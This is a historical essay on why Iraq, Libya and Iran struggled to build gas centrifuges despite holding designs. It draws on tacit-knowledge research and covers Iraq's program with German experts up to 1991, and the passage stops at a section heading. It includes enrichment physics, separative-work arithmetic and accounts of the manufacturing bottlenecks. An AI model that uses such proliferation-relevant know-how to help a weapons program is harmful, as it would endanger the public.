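# Tacit knowledge and manufacturing failure in the centrifuge programs of Iraq, Libya and Iran, and what they suggest about the spread of dangerous AI

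## How a gas centrifuge works and what its drawings leave out

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast to separate out gas with a slightly higher concentration of the lighter isotope, uranium-235. Thousands of centrifuges working together can enrich uranium for power-station fuel or, if the operators carry the process much further, for nuclear weapons. From the late 1980s onward, Iraq, Libya and Iran each acquired centrifuge designs and parts in secret. Iraq got its drawings from German engineers who had worked on a European program. Libya and Iran bought theirs from the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had taken designs from the same program. Even with these designs and parts, Iraq and Libya never had a working plant, and Iran, which began buying in 1987, needed about two decades to get one running.

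One explanation is that drawings leave out know-how, which engineers learn by doing the work or by working beside someone who can do it. Someone who buys only the documents has to develop that know-how again. People who worry about dangerous AI face a similar question about whether someone who obtains a published method or a trained model's files can use them. To judge whether a lack of know-how caused any delay, it helps to understand first what makes a centrifuge hard to build.

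### Separating isotopes by spinning

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. Only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the isotope whose nuclei split readily enough to sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, and weapon-grade uranium has about 90 per cent. Raising the share of uranium-235 is called enrichment. The two isotopes react chemically in nearly the same way, so industrial plants separate them by mass. They first turn the uranium into uranium hexafluoride, a fluorine compound that becomes a gas when gently heated. Molecules containing uranium-235 are less than 1 per cent lighter than those containing uranium-238.

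A gas centrifuge separates isotopes in its rotor, a thin-walled spinning tube. The gas inside spins with the rotor and crowds against the wall, the heavier molecules slightly more than the lighter ones, which leaves the gas nearer the axis a little richer in uranium-235. At equilibrium, the ratio of the two isotopes at the axis differs from the ratio at the wall by a factor of exp(ΔM·v²/2RT), where ΔM is the difference in molar mass, v the speed of the wall, T the temperature and R the gas constant. The gas also circulates slowly, along the axis in one direction and along the wall in the other, which builds up this small radial difference over the length of the tube. Richer gas collects at one end and poorer gas at the other, and fixed pipes draw off the two streams.

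Output therefore rises with speed and with length. In the 1940s, the physicist Paul Dirac calculated that the theoretical maximum output grows with the fourth power of the wall speed and in direct proportion to the length. Real machines fall short of this maximum, and their output rises roughly with the square of the speed. At that rate, a 20 per cent increase in speed raises output by about 44 per cent.

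The strength of the rotor wall limits how fast the rotor can spin. Each piece of the wall would fly off in a straight line if the rest did not hold it, and the resulting stress equals the material's density times the square of the wall speed. A thicker wall doesn't help, because the added material increases the load as much as the strength. The speed limit therefore depends on the material's ratio of strength to density, which is high in only a few materials: strong aluminium alloys, maraging steel (a very strong steel that is hard to form into precise thin tubes) and carbon fibre set in resin. A program that wants more output from each machine thus tends to move towards materials that are harder to work.

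A rotor resonates at certain speeds, bending back and forth with growing force, and the longer the tube, the lower the speed at which this starts. A subcritical rotor stays below its first bending resonance, so it has to be short. A supercritical rotor is longer and more productive, but it must pass through one or more resonances to reach working speed, and the bending can destroy it if the engineers have not damped the motion well.

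The rotor must also be balanced. The force from a small off-centre mass grows with the square of the spin rate, so an error too small to matter in an ordinary engine can wreck a centrifuge. The bearings must hold the rotor steady for years with almost no friction, and must give a little when it wobbles. The rotor spins in a vacuum because air would drag on it and heat it. The vacuum must also keep out moisture, which reacts with uranium hexafluoride to form corrosive products and solid deposits. These requirements affect one another, so a bearing that works well with one rotor may fail with another that is a little less straight.

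A single centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers pipe many of them into a cascade. Each stage enriches the output of the one before and sends its depleted gas back to an earlier stage. Engineers add stages to reach a higher enrichment and add machines within a stage to process more gas. Even after a centrifuge has run well alone on a test stand, it must still run in a cascade, where a crash can disrupt the flow of gas through the machines around it. Operators must learn to isolate a failed machine without losing the rest.

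### How many machines, and how many good ones

The standard measure of enrichment effort is the separative work unit, or SWU, and a centrifuge's output is given in SWU a year. Separative work is calculated with a function that assigns a value to each kilogram of uranium according to its share x of uranium-235: V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)]. It equals the value of the product plus the value of the waste, minus the value of the feed. To produce one kilogram of uranium containing 90 per cent uranium-235, leaving 0.3 per cent in the waste, a plant needs about 218 kilograms of natural uranium and about 193 SWU, usually rounded to 200.

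A plant making 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year therefore needs about 3,000 SWU a year. That takes 1,500 machines if each delivers 2 SWU a year, close to what Iraq's engineers were aiming for, or 3,750 if each delivers 0.8, close to what Iran's first type has given in service. Both counts assume that every machine runs all year, so breakdowns raise the number needed.

With numbers like these, small faults in manufacture become large ones. As an illustration, not a measurement of any real program, suppose a centrifuge works only if its makers get each of 100 independent steps right. A workshop that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will find that about 37 per cent of its machines work (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times). One that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will find that about 0.6 per cent work, or one machine in 170. To end up with 1,500 good centrifuges,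 the better workshop must build about 4,100 and the worse one about 250,000, which is too many for it ever to have a plant.

The same model implies that trial and error teaches most to engineers who are already nearly competent. In the better workshop, most failed machines have exactly one fault, so an engineer who fixes a fault gets a working machine 58 per cent of the time. In the worse workshop, the average machine has five faults, and fixing one produces a working machine only about 3 times in 100. The rest of the time the centrifuge fails again, perhaps in the same way, and the engineer may conclude that the repair was mistaken.

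The percentages in this example are invented and don't estimate anyone's true yield. Real production is easier in some ways, because inspectors catch bad parts before assembly and many steps tolerate sloppy work. It is harder in others, because faults come in batches, and one bad delivery of material or one wrongly set machine tool can spoil hundreds of rotors. But wherever many things must all be right at once, a shop whose work is good by everyday standards can still produce mostly scrap.

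### Knowledge that people have and documents lack

A drawing specifies a part's shape, its material and how precisely it must be made. It does not show a machinist how to achieve that precision, or show an engineer which of its hundreds of figures are critical and which the designer included out of habit. Knowledge that people can write down and pass on in documents or files is called explicit. The knowledge missing from the drawing is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down, and perhaps nobody can. People learn it by practice or from someone who has it.

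The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had emigrated to Britain. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA journal Studies in Intelligence, quotes Polanyi's summary of the idea, "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi had a political reason to care about this, because some British scientists in the 1930s and 1940s wanted the state to plan research. He held that the knowledge research depends on is too personal for any state to possess, so scientists had to govern themselves. Historians and sociologists later kept the concept and mostly dropped the politics. Dennis's example is the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator that Ernest Lawrence invented at Berkeley. Lawrence's group published many papers on it, yet builders elsewhere often failed until one of his students was there to help. Even Merle Tuve,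 an outstanding experimental physicist in Washington, brought in a Berkeley graduate before trying to build one.

The empirical basis for the idea came from a study of lasers. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, followed laboratories trying to copy a new kind of carbon dioxide gas laser that ran at atmospheric pressure, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced early in 1970. He found seven British laboratories that had built or were building one in the summer of 1971, interviewed people at all of them, and then went to the five North American laboratories from which the technique had come. The case suited him because it was small and because it was easy to tell whether a laser worked. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built one of the simpler models before could build another in a few days.

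No laboratory Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished drafts and internal reports, though several had tried. Those that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, often repeatedly, or had exchanged staff with one. Four of the twelve transfers he traced involved people moving for a long period. Every laboratory that passed on the skill had built a working laser. Two respondents described failed attempts to learn from someone who knew all the details but had never built one. Another group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a successful laser, but could not get it to work or see why, and gave up.

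Collins explained one of the hidden difficulties in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). A lead that is too long has too much inductance, which resists sudden changes in current, and this laser needed a very sudden one. People who had seen a working model built a metal frame to hold a large, heavy capacitor close to the electrode. People who worked from the circuit diagram, which doesn't show how far apart the parts are, put the capacitor on the bench, the obvious place for it, and the lead came out too long.

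Not knowing which details matter can also lead builders to aim for more precision than they need. For one version of the laser, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and left the impression that the shape had to be very exact. One laboratory found the machining impossible. Another filed the electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins estimated that cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 in this case. A program that copies a design may waste years on unnecessary precision because its engineers cannot tell which requirements on the drawing matter.

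Collins's evidence came from only seven laboratories, and he thought the field was probably unusually well suited to his thesis because it was new and experimental. He also recorded a good deal of secrecy. Universities competed with one another, and scientists wrote the early papers mainly to claim priority. One said he had "always told the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". So the failure of written sources does not prove that the missing knowledge could not have been written down. By the time Collins published, an article had appeared with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, and an American university was trying to build a laser from it. The team there had begun by phoning the authors to ask whether the figures were correct.

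Such delays can last much longer than those over the laser. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) examines a measurement of the quality factor of sapphire, which describes how slowly a vibrating crystal loses its energy. Russian physicists made the measurement about 20 years before anyone in the West, where it was first repeated in the summer of 1999 after some years of effort. Collins attributed "at least some" of the delay to missing tacit knowledge. That caution is justified because it is hard to tell how much each cause contributed to a delay, even when its length is known.

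Collins also came to disagree with Polanyi about where tacit knowledge is held. According to Taber's (2013) review of Collins's book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, he places an important part of it in a society rather than in any one person, and his examples include craft knowledge that passes between laboratories only when people move. If Collins is right, a state that hires one expert gets only part of what made that expert effective, because the rest stays with the expert's former colleagues and suppliers.

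### The case for "uninventing" the bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) make the boldest claim for tacit knowledge in the nuclear field. Their paper, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, disputes the common view that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. The argument appears again, with Spinardi as co-author, in MacKenzie's book *Knowing Machines* (1996). Explicit knowledge survives anything short of social catastrophe once it is in enough libraries, they argue, but skills decay without practice and are lost if the last people who have them die without training anyone. Anyone who wants the skills back has no sufficient set of instructions to copy, and may find reinventing them about as hard as inventing them the first time. If bomb-making depends on such skills, a long enough pause, perhaps two generations, would leave the world with the documents but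 without the ability to build a bomb.

MacKenzie and Spinardi offer three bodies of evidence on whether designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge. The first is the history of Los Alamos, the wartime American laboratory. By April 1943 the idea of the bomb was essentially in place, and a physicist could explain it to newcomers in five lectures. Eugene Wigner, later a Nobel laureate, warned a friend against joining the laboratory because the job would be too easy once the nuclear material was available. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who became the laboratory's director, had thought that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones might solve the theoretical problems. In less than three years the technical staff grew to around 3,000, and much of their work had gone into practical matters that had looked simple in advance.

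They also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the American weapons laboratories, including designers and computing specialists, about how weapons were designed, not about any weapon's features. The laboratories' computer models by then ran to as many as a million lines of code, but the designers insisted that the models were approximations and that someone had to judge when to trust them. They thought a prediction was pretty good if the test came within 25 per cent of the predicted yield. A newcomer with the right physics background needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. In the late 1980s the country had some fifty to seventy good designers, depending on who was counting. One of them had tried to write down what he knew in a classified textbook but gave up because he found it "too dynamic".

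The evidence about production in the interviews and laboratory documents is less famous than the designers' testimony but more relevant to the centrifuge. Parts arrived with nicks and scratches even in the world's most experienced weapons industry, which was making its own designs. Discarding or fully testing every part would have cost too much, so the factories sent reports to the laboratories, where designers decided whether each defect mattered. At one laboratory in the late 1980s, designers handled 150 to 200 such queries a month for each weapon system. Laboratory staff admitted that the documentation had never been exact enough to guarantee an identical product, and that workers in the plants learned to make up for what it left out.

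The remaining evidence concerns the spread of weapons between countries. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, passed on a detailed description of the first American bomb. Soviet scientists had Stalin's full backing to copy it but took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Their leader later said that his people still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. Within the United States, Livermore, the second weapons laboratory, had access to the first laboratory's documents, but both of its opening tests, in 1953, failed.

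Each of these cases has a weakness, and MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge most of them. The designers were resisting a ban on nuclear tests, so they had an interest in describing their craft as irreplaceable, and they worked on highly refined weapons that leave little margin for error. Livermore failed partly because it had chosen not to copy. The Soviet Union had to build an entire nuclear industry in a country ruined by war, so its four years cannot all be put down to missing know-how. Every other country's first test seems to have succeeded, which would be surprising if the necessary skill were local and nearly impossible to transmit. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that those countries reinvented the skill before they tested. That is plausible, but it means that the need for tacit knowledge adds time and cost to a weapons program without preventing it from succeeding.

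They also give three reasons for not pressing the conclusion too far. A later program knows that the task is possible, which spares it doubt and dead ends. It can draw on skills from civil nuclear power and ordinary military engineering. And cruder routes may need less skill than any known program has used. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a summary for the newspaper The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore warned that their research did not rule out people who were ready to take short cuts making a crude device fairly quickly. Even so, *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) still counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

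The study is about designing weapons, and a centrifuge program is easier in some ways and harder in others. Full nuclear tests are rare and costly, and they destroy the instruments nearest to them. A centrifuge workshop can spin one rotor after another and examine the wreckage, so its engineers should learn faster by trial and error. But an enrichment plant needs thousands of machines that run for years, while a bomb program needs a modest number of devices that skilled people can give close attention and that each have to work only once. The testimony about scratched parts and incomplete specifications therefore applies to centrifuges better than the testimony about designers' judgement.

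Dennis relies on the same histories, so his article adds a useful judgement more than it adds evidence. He calls a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. A program without it will probably fail more often in its early stages, spend more on trial and error, and take longer. His claim is about the size of a know-how gap, meaning the time, failures and money it takes to get from designs and parts to working machines, and one can look for that gap in a particular country's record.

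### Unwritable, unwritten and secret

MacKenzie and Spinardi define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be)" made fully explicit. This definition covers both knowledge that could be made explicit but hasn't been and knowledge that perhaps never can be. Outsiders easily confuse both kinds with knowledge that is explicit but kept secret.

Some knowledge cannot be written down. Nobody learns to ride a bicycle from a manual, and the weapon designer abandoned the textbook despite having the time, the clearance and the wish to write everything down. A buyer can get such knowledge only through practice or long contact with people who have it, unless someone builds a machine that makes the skill unnecessary. Dennis recalls, for example, that at first only one gifted technician in a given laboratory could get PCR, the standard method of copying DNA, to work. Today laboratories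 buy an apparatus and train people to use it.

Other knowledge could be stated in a sentence, but nobody has written it down. The distance between the capacitor and the electrode was one example. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes another from Iran's program, based on a television interview with the head of the country's atomic energy organisation. Centrifuges were going out of balance and destroying themselves, and engineers eventually traced the failures to technicians who had assembled the machines with bare hands and left traces of sweat and skin on the parts. Carrigan presents this as an example of tacit knowledge, which it is on the wide definition, but an instruction to wear gloves solved the problem. She estimates that the program lost a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks of work. That is a small setback, but dozens of such omissions would add up to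 a large one, because each would cause its own crashes before anyone found the cause. The official described this problem after it had been solved, and officials have less reason to talk about the problems that remain.

Finally, secret knowledge is often explicit. Its owners may have written it down but refuse to share it, or they may answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing more, as some of the laser builders did. A seller of centrifuge drawings may also hold back a part to sell later. Theft, a leak or a large enough payment can supply this kind of knowledge overnight, but not a skill that comes only with practice.

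It is hard to tell from outside which kind of knowledge a failing workshop lacks until something helps. If a fuller set of documents solves the problem, the missing knowledge was secret or merely unwritten, but if only people can help, at least some of it was harder to put on paper. Carrigan found that states which built weapons, or came close, almost never recruited foreigners for significant work. They sent their own scientists abroad for training and brought them home, as South Africa did with five laboratory heads who had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. This fits the view that people pass on skills by working side by side, but countries that simply needed educated physicists would have done the same.

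A centrifuge program can also fail for reasons other than missing know-how. Several of these can be present in the same country at once, so comparing many programs is a better test than studying any single history. Managers may set impossible deadlines, change the goal halfway or frighten engineers into hiding their failures. The chosen design may be too delicate for the workshops that have to make it, or perform too poorly to be worth making. The country may lack the precision workshops and reliable suppliers that even a skilled team needs. Foreign governments may interfere through export controls, sabotage or war. The leadership may also want the option of building a plant more than the plant itself, and fund the program accordingly.

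## Iraq, 1987 to 1991, from court testimony and inspections

Iraq's centrifuge program began in August 1987 and ended with the war of early 1991. It acquired classified drawings and hired three German specialists who had built centrifuges professionally, so its record shows what experts can add to documents. By the end it had a test machine that could enrich a little uranium, but no cascade, and its engineers had not mastered the rotors that their designs required.

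### The witnesses and their motives

Most of the detailed evidence comes from people who had reasons to slant it. In 1994 a German court convicted senior managers at H+H Metalform, the company through which Iraq found its experts, of breaking export laws on conventional arms and ballistic missiles. Karl-Heinz Schaab, the last of the three experts to join, gave a statement to a court in Munich in 1999. *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*, published in 2003 by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, combines testimony from these cases and interviews with the Germans and Iraqis involved.

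Inspectors supplied much of the remaining evidence. After the war, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear program and sent in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check. Iraq's first declaration, in April 1991, left out both of the main centrifuge sites, according to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a digest of the inspectors' reports by the Federation of American Scientists. Iraq released much more about centrifuges only after August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen the program, fled to Jordan.

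Iraqi officials kept changing their story. The inspectors' fourth consolidated report (French text: IAEA, *Quatrième rapport unifié du Directeur général de l'Agence internationale de l'énergie atomique*, 1997) describes a conversation about secret purchasing. The Iraqis first said their intelligence service had played no part in the purchasing. When the inspectors produced documents that proved otherwise, the Iraqis promised to investigate, and later explained that the service's part had been so small that they had forgotten it.

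The sources had different reasons to distort their accounts. Dietrich Hinze, a co-owner of H+H, had to deny knowing that he was supplying a uranium program. The experts wanted to look naive in court, but they were also somewhat proud of skills that a government had paid for. Iraqi officials wanted sanctions to end, so they had reason to make the program look weak. The institute works against the spread of nuclear weapons, and its case is stronger if Iraq came close to building one. The minutes that the buyers and sellers signed in 1989 to hold one another to deadlines deserve more trust than what any of them said in the 1990s.

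### A machine from the open literature

After Israel bombed a French-built reactor near Baghdad in June 1981, Iraqi planners compared ways of enriching uranium and rejected the centrifuge as too difficult. According to *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright 1997), they preferred electromagnetic separation, which sorts the isotopes with large magnets. Its equipment is big and stands still, which suited inexperienced engineers. Albright took part in the inspections and belongs to the institute that published the case study, so the two accounts are not independent.

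The centrifuge work started six years later, when a group under Mahdi Obeidi left the main nuclear research centre and moved to Rashdiya, on the northern edge of Baghdad. Inspectors attributed the split mainly to bad relations between Obeidi and Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, who ran the electromagnetic program, and to the group's belief that Jaffar's program was too slow. Khidhir Hamza, a senior official who later left Iraq, told Albright a less flattering version, in which Obeidi boasted to Kamel that he could already separate uranium by another method, failed when Kamel asked him to prove it, and blamed Jaffar. In both versions, Obeidi began work under a powerful patron who expected results.

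His group started with an old, inefficient and unclassified design by Jesse Beams, an American physicist who had developed centrifuges in the 1930s and 1940s and published widely. The engineers had built their first machine by the end of 1987, but it vibrated too much, leaked and used too much power. They knew that Iraq's factories were weak, so they supervised the production of the precision parts and checked each one with the manufacturer, but they still had to reject many. Albright blames poor machine tools, inexperienced staff and a shortage of suitable cutting tools.

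For a long time the centrifuge did not reach its design speed, and nobody at Rashdiya knew why. The program then imported a sophisticated balancing machine from Germany, and the engineers discovered that the workshops had machined the rotating parts badly and left them unbalanced. After they corrected this, the centrifuge ran much faster. An experienced builder might have suspected imbalance from the start, but the Iraqis found the fault without a teacher, using an instrument they could buy.

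The Beams machine never enriched uranium. It spun too slowly when it was full of gas, and by mid-1989 the engineers were testing it with a mixture of other gases. They then cancelled the project but let it run until the end of the year as training. Iraqi officials later said that, without it, the German designs that arrived in August 1988 "might have looked strange". That remark describes well how an organisation gains what scholars of technology call absorptive capacity, the ability to take in outside technology and make it work. The officials had spent two years on a machine that failed at its main purpose, so they had a motive to find value in it. But according to the case study, they had expected this benefit from the beginning, since they knew that better designs existed and chose the one they could get.

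### Busse and Stemmler

In early 1988 the program turned to H+H, a German maker of flow-forming machines, which squeeze metal into thin-walled tubes. An Iraqi trading company owned half of H+H. Adel Ali Ridha, who was in charge of materials for the centrifuge program, said he had asked H+H outright for help with centrifuges. Hinze said the requests came piecemeal and nobody mentioned centrifuges.

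Hinze soon offered the Iraqis an expert, Walter Busse, a retiree working as a consultant. Busse had run the production of steel centrifuges at MAN New Technology, a Munich company that made them for Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment group. In April or May 1988 he went to Baghdad with Hinze, where the Iraqis showed them about 120 drawings, some of which Busse recognised as centrifuge parts. The two Germans explained how to make the parts and what machines to buy. Eight years later, senior Iraqis still called the use of maraging steel in centrifuges "Busse technology", although they had found some of his knowledge out of date and Hinze had complained that Busse contradicted himself.

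Busse recommended a former colleague, Bruno Stemmler, a physical chemist who had directed MAN's first separation laboratory. Stemmler had lost that position in 1972 and still resented it. In August 1988 he flew to Baghdad with a 20-to-30-centimetre stack of centrifuge documents in his bag, many of them classified. Hinze saw the stack at Frankfurt airport and asked for a seat elsewhere on the plane. When he asked at dinner that evening whether bringing the documents wasn't dangerous, Stemmler replied that the "documents are my know-how". The documents described early Urenco-type machines, which were far better than the Beams machine and considerably harder to build.

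The Iraqis took Stemmler to Rashdiya, where a test stand had vacuum trouble. He could hear the stands running as he walked up, which told him that the vacuum was poor, because a machine spinning in a good vacuum should be quiet from outside. That fact is easy to write down, but Stemmler knew to listen for the noise because he had spent years in a room with about twenty test stands. He repaired the vacuum fairly easily. The case study calls this help "rather mundane" but says that it cleared an important bottleneck.

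The Iraqis told the institute that Stemmler's drawings and documents were his most significant contribution, followed by their discussions with him. He had forgotten a good deal and was sometimes wrong, but they found that even his wrong answers helped them think a problem through. Between September 1988 and February 1989, they produced four designs of their own from what he and Busse had given them. Albright judges the German designs "critical, but not sufficient", because they did not specify every part. The Iraqis had to work out the missing specifications without foreign help and set up their own testing and small-scale manufacturing.

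One of Stemmler's specialities was a protective coating for steel parts, which he and a few colleagues at MAN had developed and patented. He gave the Iraqis the patent, extra notes and advice on the equipment, and he thought this was enough for them to begin. But he said that it "takes a long time to develop a feeling for the process", and even after explaining the method in person, he expected to spend many months in Iraq "making experiments together". He was also negotiating for a professorship in Baghdad, with demands that included a house on the Tigris, a butler and a car with a driver, so he had a strong incentive to say that the Iraqis could not use his knowledge without him.

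### Steel rotors that nobody could make

The new designs used rotors of maraging steel. Iraq could not make them yet, so in late 1988 or early 1989 H+H agreed to supply about fifty for a first batch of test machines. In December 1988 H+H also signed a 6.3 million mark contract to sell Iraq a flow-forming machine and related equipment, so that Iraq could later make its own rotors.

H+H could not make an acceptable rotor. Iraqi engineers met Busse, Stemmler and Hinze in Iraq, Austria and Germany through the spring and summer of 1989 to discuss the problem. According to minutes from Baghdad that July, the Iraqis complained that H+H "must put much more efforts" into the work and demanded that it prove the new machine could do the job before shipping it. Employees later testified that they worked long hours on the tubes and talked over meals about their use in uranium separation. In September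 the parties agreed that H+H would guarantee delivery in November and that two Iraqi specialists would stay at its plant during the next trials, but H+H never supplied an adequate number of rotors.

This looks like strong evidence that know-how matters, since H+H, a specialised German company, failed at the task even though it employed Busse, MAN's former head of production. MAN had also found the task hard under Busse, and a former senior scientist there recalled that the company kept its first correct tube as a prized object. Busse's failure to repeat the work at H+H fits Collins's view that a hired expert's effectiveness depends partly on the colleagues and suppliers he leaves behind.

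But H+H may not have had the right equipment. In trials of the machine, Hinze concluded that some of its working parts were not precise enough for centrifuge rotors. The steel for those trials was also bad. When H+H complained, the supplier explained that it had made the steel about ten years earlier for MAN, which had rejected it, and had kept it in stock ever since. Someone at MAN could have explained in one line that the steel was unsuitable.

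Brazil had the same trouble with the same make of machine. H+H had delivered its first flow-forming machine to the Brazilian navy in early 1984, to make rocket parts. When Hinze visited in 1987, the Brazilians were using it to make maraging steel rotors but couldn't get the walls even enough. They were still struggling when he returned in 1989 or 1990. The machine worked very well for rocket parts, which require much less precision. Hinze believed that Brazil eventually gave up on steel and turned to carbon fibre. He is the only source for this account, but people seldom invent stories that reflect badly on their own products. Busse had advised the Brazilians as well as H+H, and both used the same make of machine, so neither case shows whether the fault lay with the machine or with his teaching.

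The Brazilian affair also shows that these clients were buying advice from people with a financial interest in what they recommended. In 1988 a rival manufacturer offered Busse a commission if he could persuade the Brazilians to replace the H+H machine with one of its own. Hinze offered him 300,000 marks, twice as much, and Busse agreed to talk the Brazilians out of switching. Iraq had already bought a machine from the same rival and immediately had trouble with it. The Iraqis flew Hinze in to help, and he persuaded them that one of his machines would suit them better. He had watched the Brazilians fail the year before, and he later said that the Iraqi rotors required the same precision. A buyer who lacks know-how cannot easily tell which advice is sound, and has to buy it from people who earn more by selling machine tools.

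### Schaab and the carbon-fibre rotors

In the summer of 1989 Iraq began to pursue carbon-fibre rotors alongside the steel ones. Carbon-fibre rotors are harder to design and make at first, but the equipment costs much less, and production is easier once learned. The second part of exportcontrols.info's *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology* covers Schaab, whom Stemmler recommended for the work. Schaab had been a laboratory technician at MAN from 1970 to 1982 and had helped develop and assemble its carbon-fibre rotors. Afterwards he and his wife set up a small company in Bavaria that made composite parts. Obeidi described him as "very good with his hands".

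By September 1989 Obeidi's superiors were losing patience. At a meeting in Baghdad, Obeidi pressed Schaab to sign a delivery schedule that Schaab thought impossible. By Schaab's account, Obeidi was shaking and said that his superiors would "cut off my head" if Schaab did not sign. Hinze took Schaab aside and told him that he did not have to meet the dates but must not get Obeidi into trouble, so Schaab signed. The minutes record a promise of twenty carbon-fibre rotors by mid-December. Schaab had not made any by mid-November, when the Iraqis called him away from a holiday in Cyprus to ask for them again.

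Schaab handed over his first sample tubes in January 1990. Within days the Iraqis asked for changes to the winding pattern and ordered more, and he made sixteen. They then found that the tubes were not balanced well enough, calculated a new and stronger design, and ordered another twenty, which brought the total to 38. Schaab did his own calculations and agreed that the new design was better. So the Iraqis could analyse a rotor well enough to improve on a specialist's product, although they could not make one. Schaab wound his rotors on a hand-operated machine in a small workshop, while H+H had failed with far more expensive equipment. He had made such rotors before and H+H had not, which favours know-how as the explanation, but the comparison is not a fair test because they used different materials.

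The first trial came at the end of a visit in April 1990, which the Iraqis had offered Schaab and his wife as a holiday. On his last three evenings they drove him to a laboratory, probably at Rashdiya. Schaab recalls in *Personal Reflections on Cooperation with Iraq in the 1980s* (2001) that a test device he had supplied months earlier was still in its original packaging. He assembled it, and it worked. He then helped assemble a complete rotor and install it in a vacuum test stand that the Iraqis had built, apparently from a design he and Stemmler had faxed them. He thought the stand was badly made, though its builders were plainly proud of it.

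The next evening they tried to run it. The vacuum was too poor and broke down when the rotor had reached only half the intended speed. Someone then switched the machine off so abruptly that the rotor was damaged. Schaab thought the stand lacked a pump that might have made it work. He flew home the next day, and there is no evidence that he returned to Iraq.

The Iraqis carried on without him and, by Albright's account, had a rotor spinning at full speed within a few months. In July 1990 they started a second stand that used uranium hexafluoride. In one run at the end of 1990, this machine's output reached the equivalent of 1.9 SWU a year, close to the 2 the Iraqis expected. That was the single machine's best recorded run, and results in the preceding months had been poorer. Inspectors thought the design might reach 2.7 with further work. Schaab had made the machine's rotor, and European companies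 had made other parts. He knew of the later success only from what Iraq had told the inspectors.

Even so, Iraq went from receiving the designs to running a centrifuge on uranium in just under two years. The engineers apparently overcame the failure of April 1990 on their own, which suggests that they had learned a good deal by then. But they still depended on Schaab for parts. In an undated letter written after the invasion of Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq's purchasing agent told him that the program urgently needed 150 more of a bearing component, of the same quality as those he had already supplied.

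### The missing middle

Schaab thought Iraq had knowledgeable scientists, many of whom had studied in Europe and the United States and knew what they wanted. He also found people who could operate machine tools. But he found too few technicians and engineers who could turn a design into a series of machining steps. He believed the Iraqis valued him because he could both plan those steps and do the machining.

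This is the most specific diagnosis in the record, and it fits facts that do not depend on Schaab's account. The calculations for the new rotor were good, but the workshops had made unbalanced parts for the Beams machine without anyone noticing. The diagnosis also explains why the program could produce four designs in half a year and then wait most of another half year for a rotor to test. However, the skills Schaab said were missing were exactly the ones he had, and a witness with less practical skill, such as Stemmler, might have noticed a different gap.

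The lack of a middle level differs somewhat from a lack of tacit knowledge. A country can train technicians, and Iraq had started to. In the second half of 1989, about twenty Iraqis took courses lasting from four days to ten weeks at Interatom, a German company that built centrifuge cascades for Urenco. They studied vacuum technology, welding, piping and the properties of maraging steel. Interatom did not know what the courses were for. The trainees later told inspectors that they had slipped into classified areas and copied the layout of the cascade piping. Interatom cancelled the courses planned for 1990 as the West German government grew suspicious. Such courses can produce competent welders in months, but they can't give anyone the equivalent of ten years' experience with rotors.

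Schaab also noticed that the Iraqis demanded too much precision. They might specify a length ten times more precisely than the part required, because they believed greater accuracy improved the chance of success, and many of their orders were nearly impossible to fulfil. They may not have known which figures mattered, as with Collins's laser builders and their electrodes. The error does the most harm when a supplier spends months refining a part that would already have worked.

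Fear may also explain this behaviour. When Schaab told the Iraqis that their demands were excessive, they often became nervous and aggressive, and he supposed that they were afraid of their superiors. An engineer who may be punished for a failure has good reason to order the most exact part available, even if he knows that looser tolerances would do, because then nobody can blame him for the specification. Schaab also had to repeat simple techniques "over and over again", which he put down to a fear of making mistakes. Language may have contributed, since Stemmler mostly spoke English with the Iraqis and Schaab could not understand it. The evidence does not show how much of the over-specification came from ignorance and how much from fear, and a program that fixed only one of these problems would still have had trouble.

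Some of the knowledge Iraq lacked was explicit, and an expert willing to share it could have written it on one page. The September 1989 minutes list the equipment needed to test a rotor before running it at full speed. A former MAN scientist who read the minutes for the institute thought that the Iraqis could not have worked out the list by themselves. He added that the devices were not very difficult to make, and that Iraq could have copied them fairly easily after working with them.

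The experts' help was also cheap. Stemmler is known to have received at least 150,000 marks, and company records suggest that Schaab's firm took in about one million for everything it supplied, including equipment and unrelated work on armour for cars. Some investigators suspected that Schaab received more through other accounts. By comparison, a single building for the planned centrifuge factory was to cost about 25 million marks. Willing experts were scarce. When Stemmler asked a colleague at MAN for documents in September 1988, the colleague refused and tried to talk him out of the project. German police questioned Stemmler, Busse and Hinze for a day in July 1989 and released them without charge, and they went on helping Iraq.

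### A factory planned around rejects

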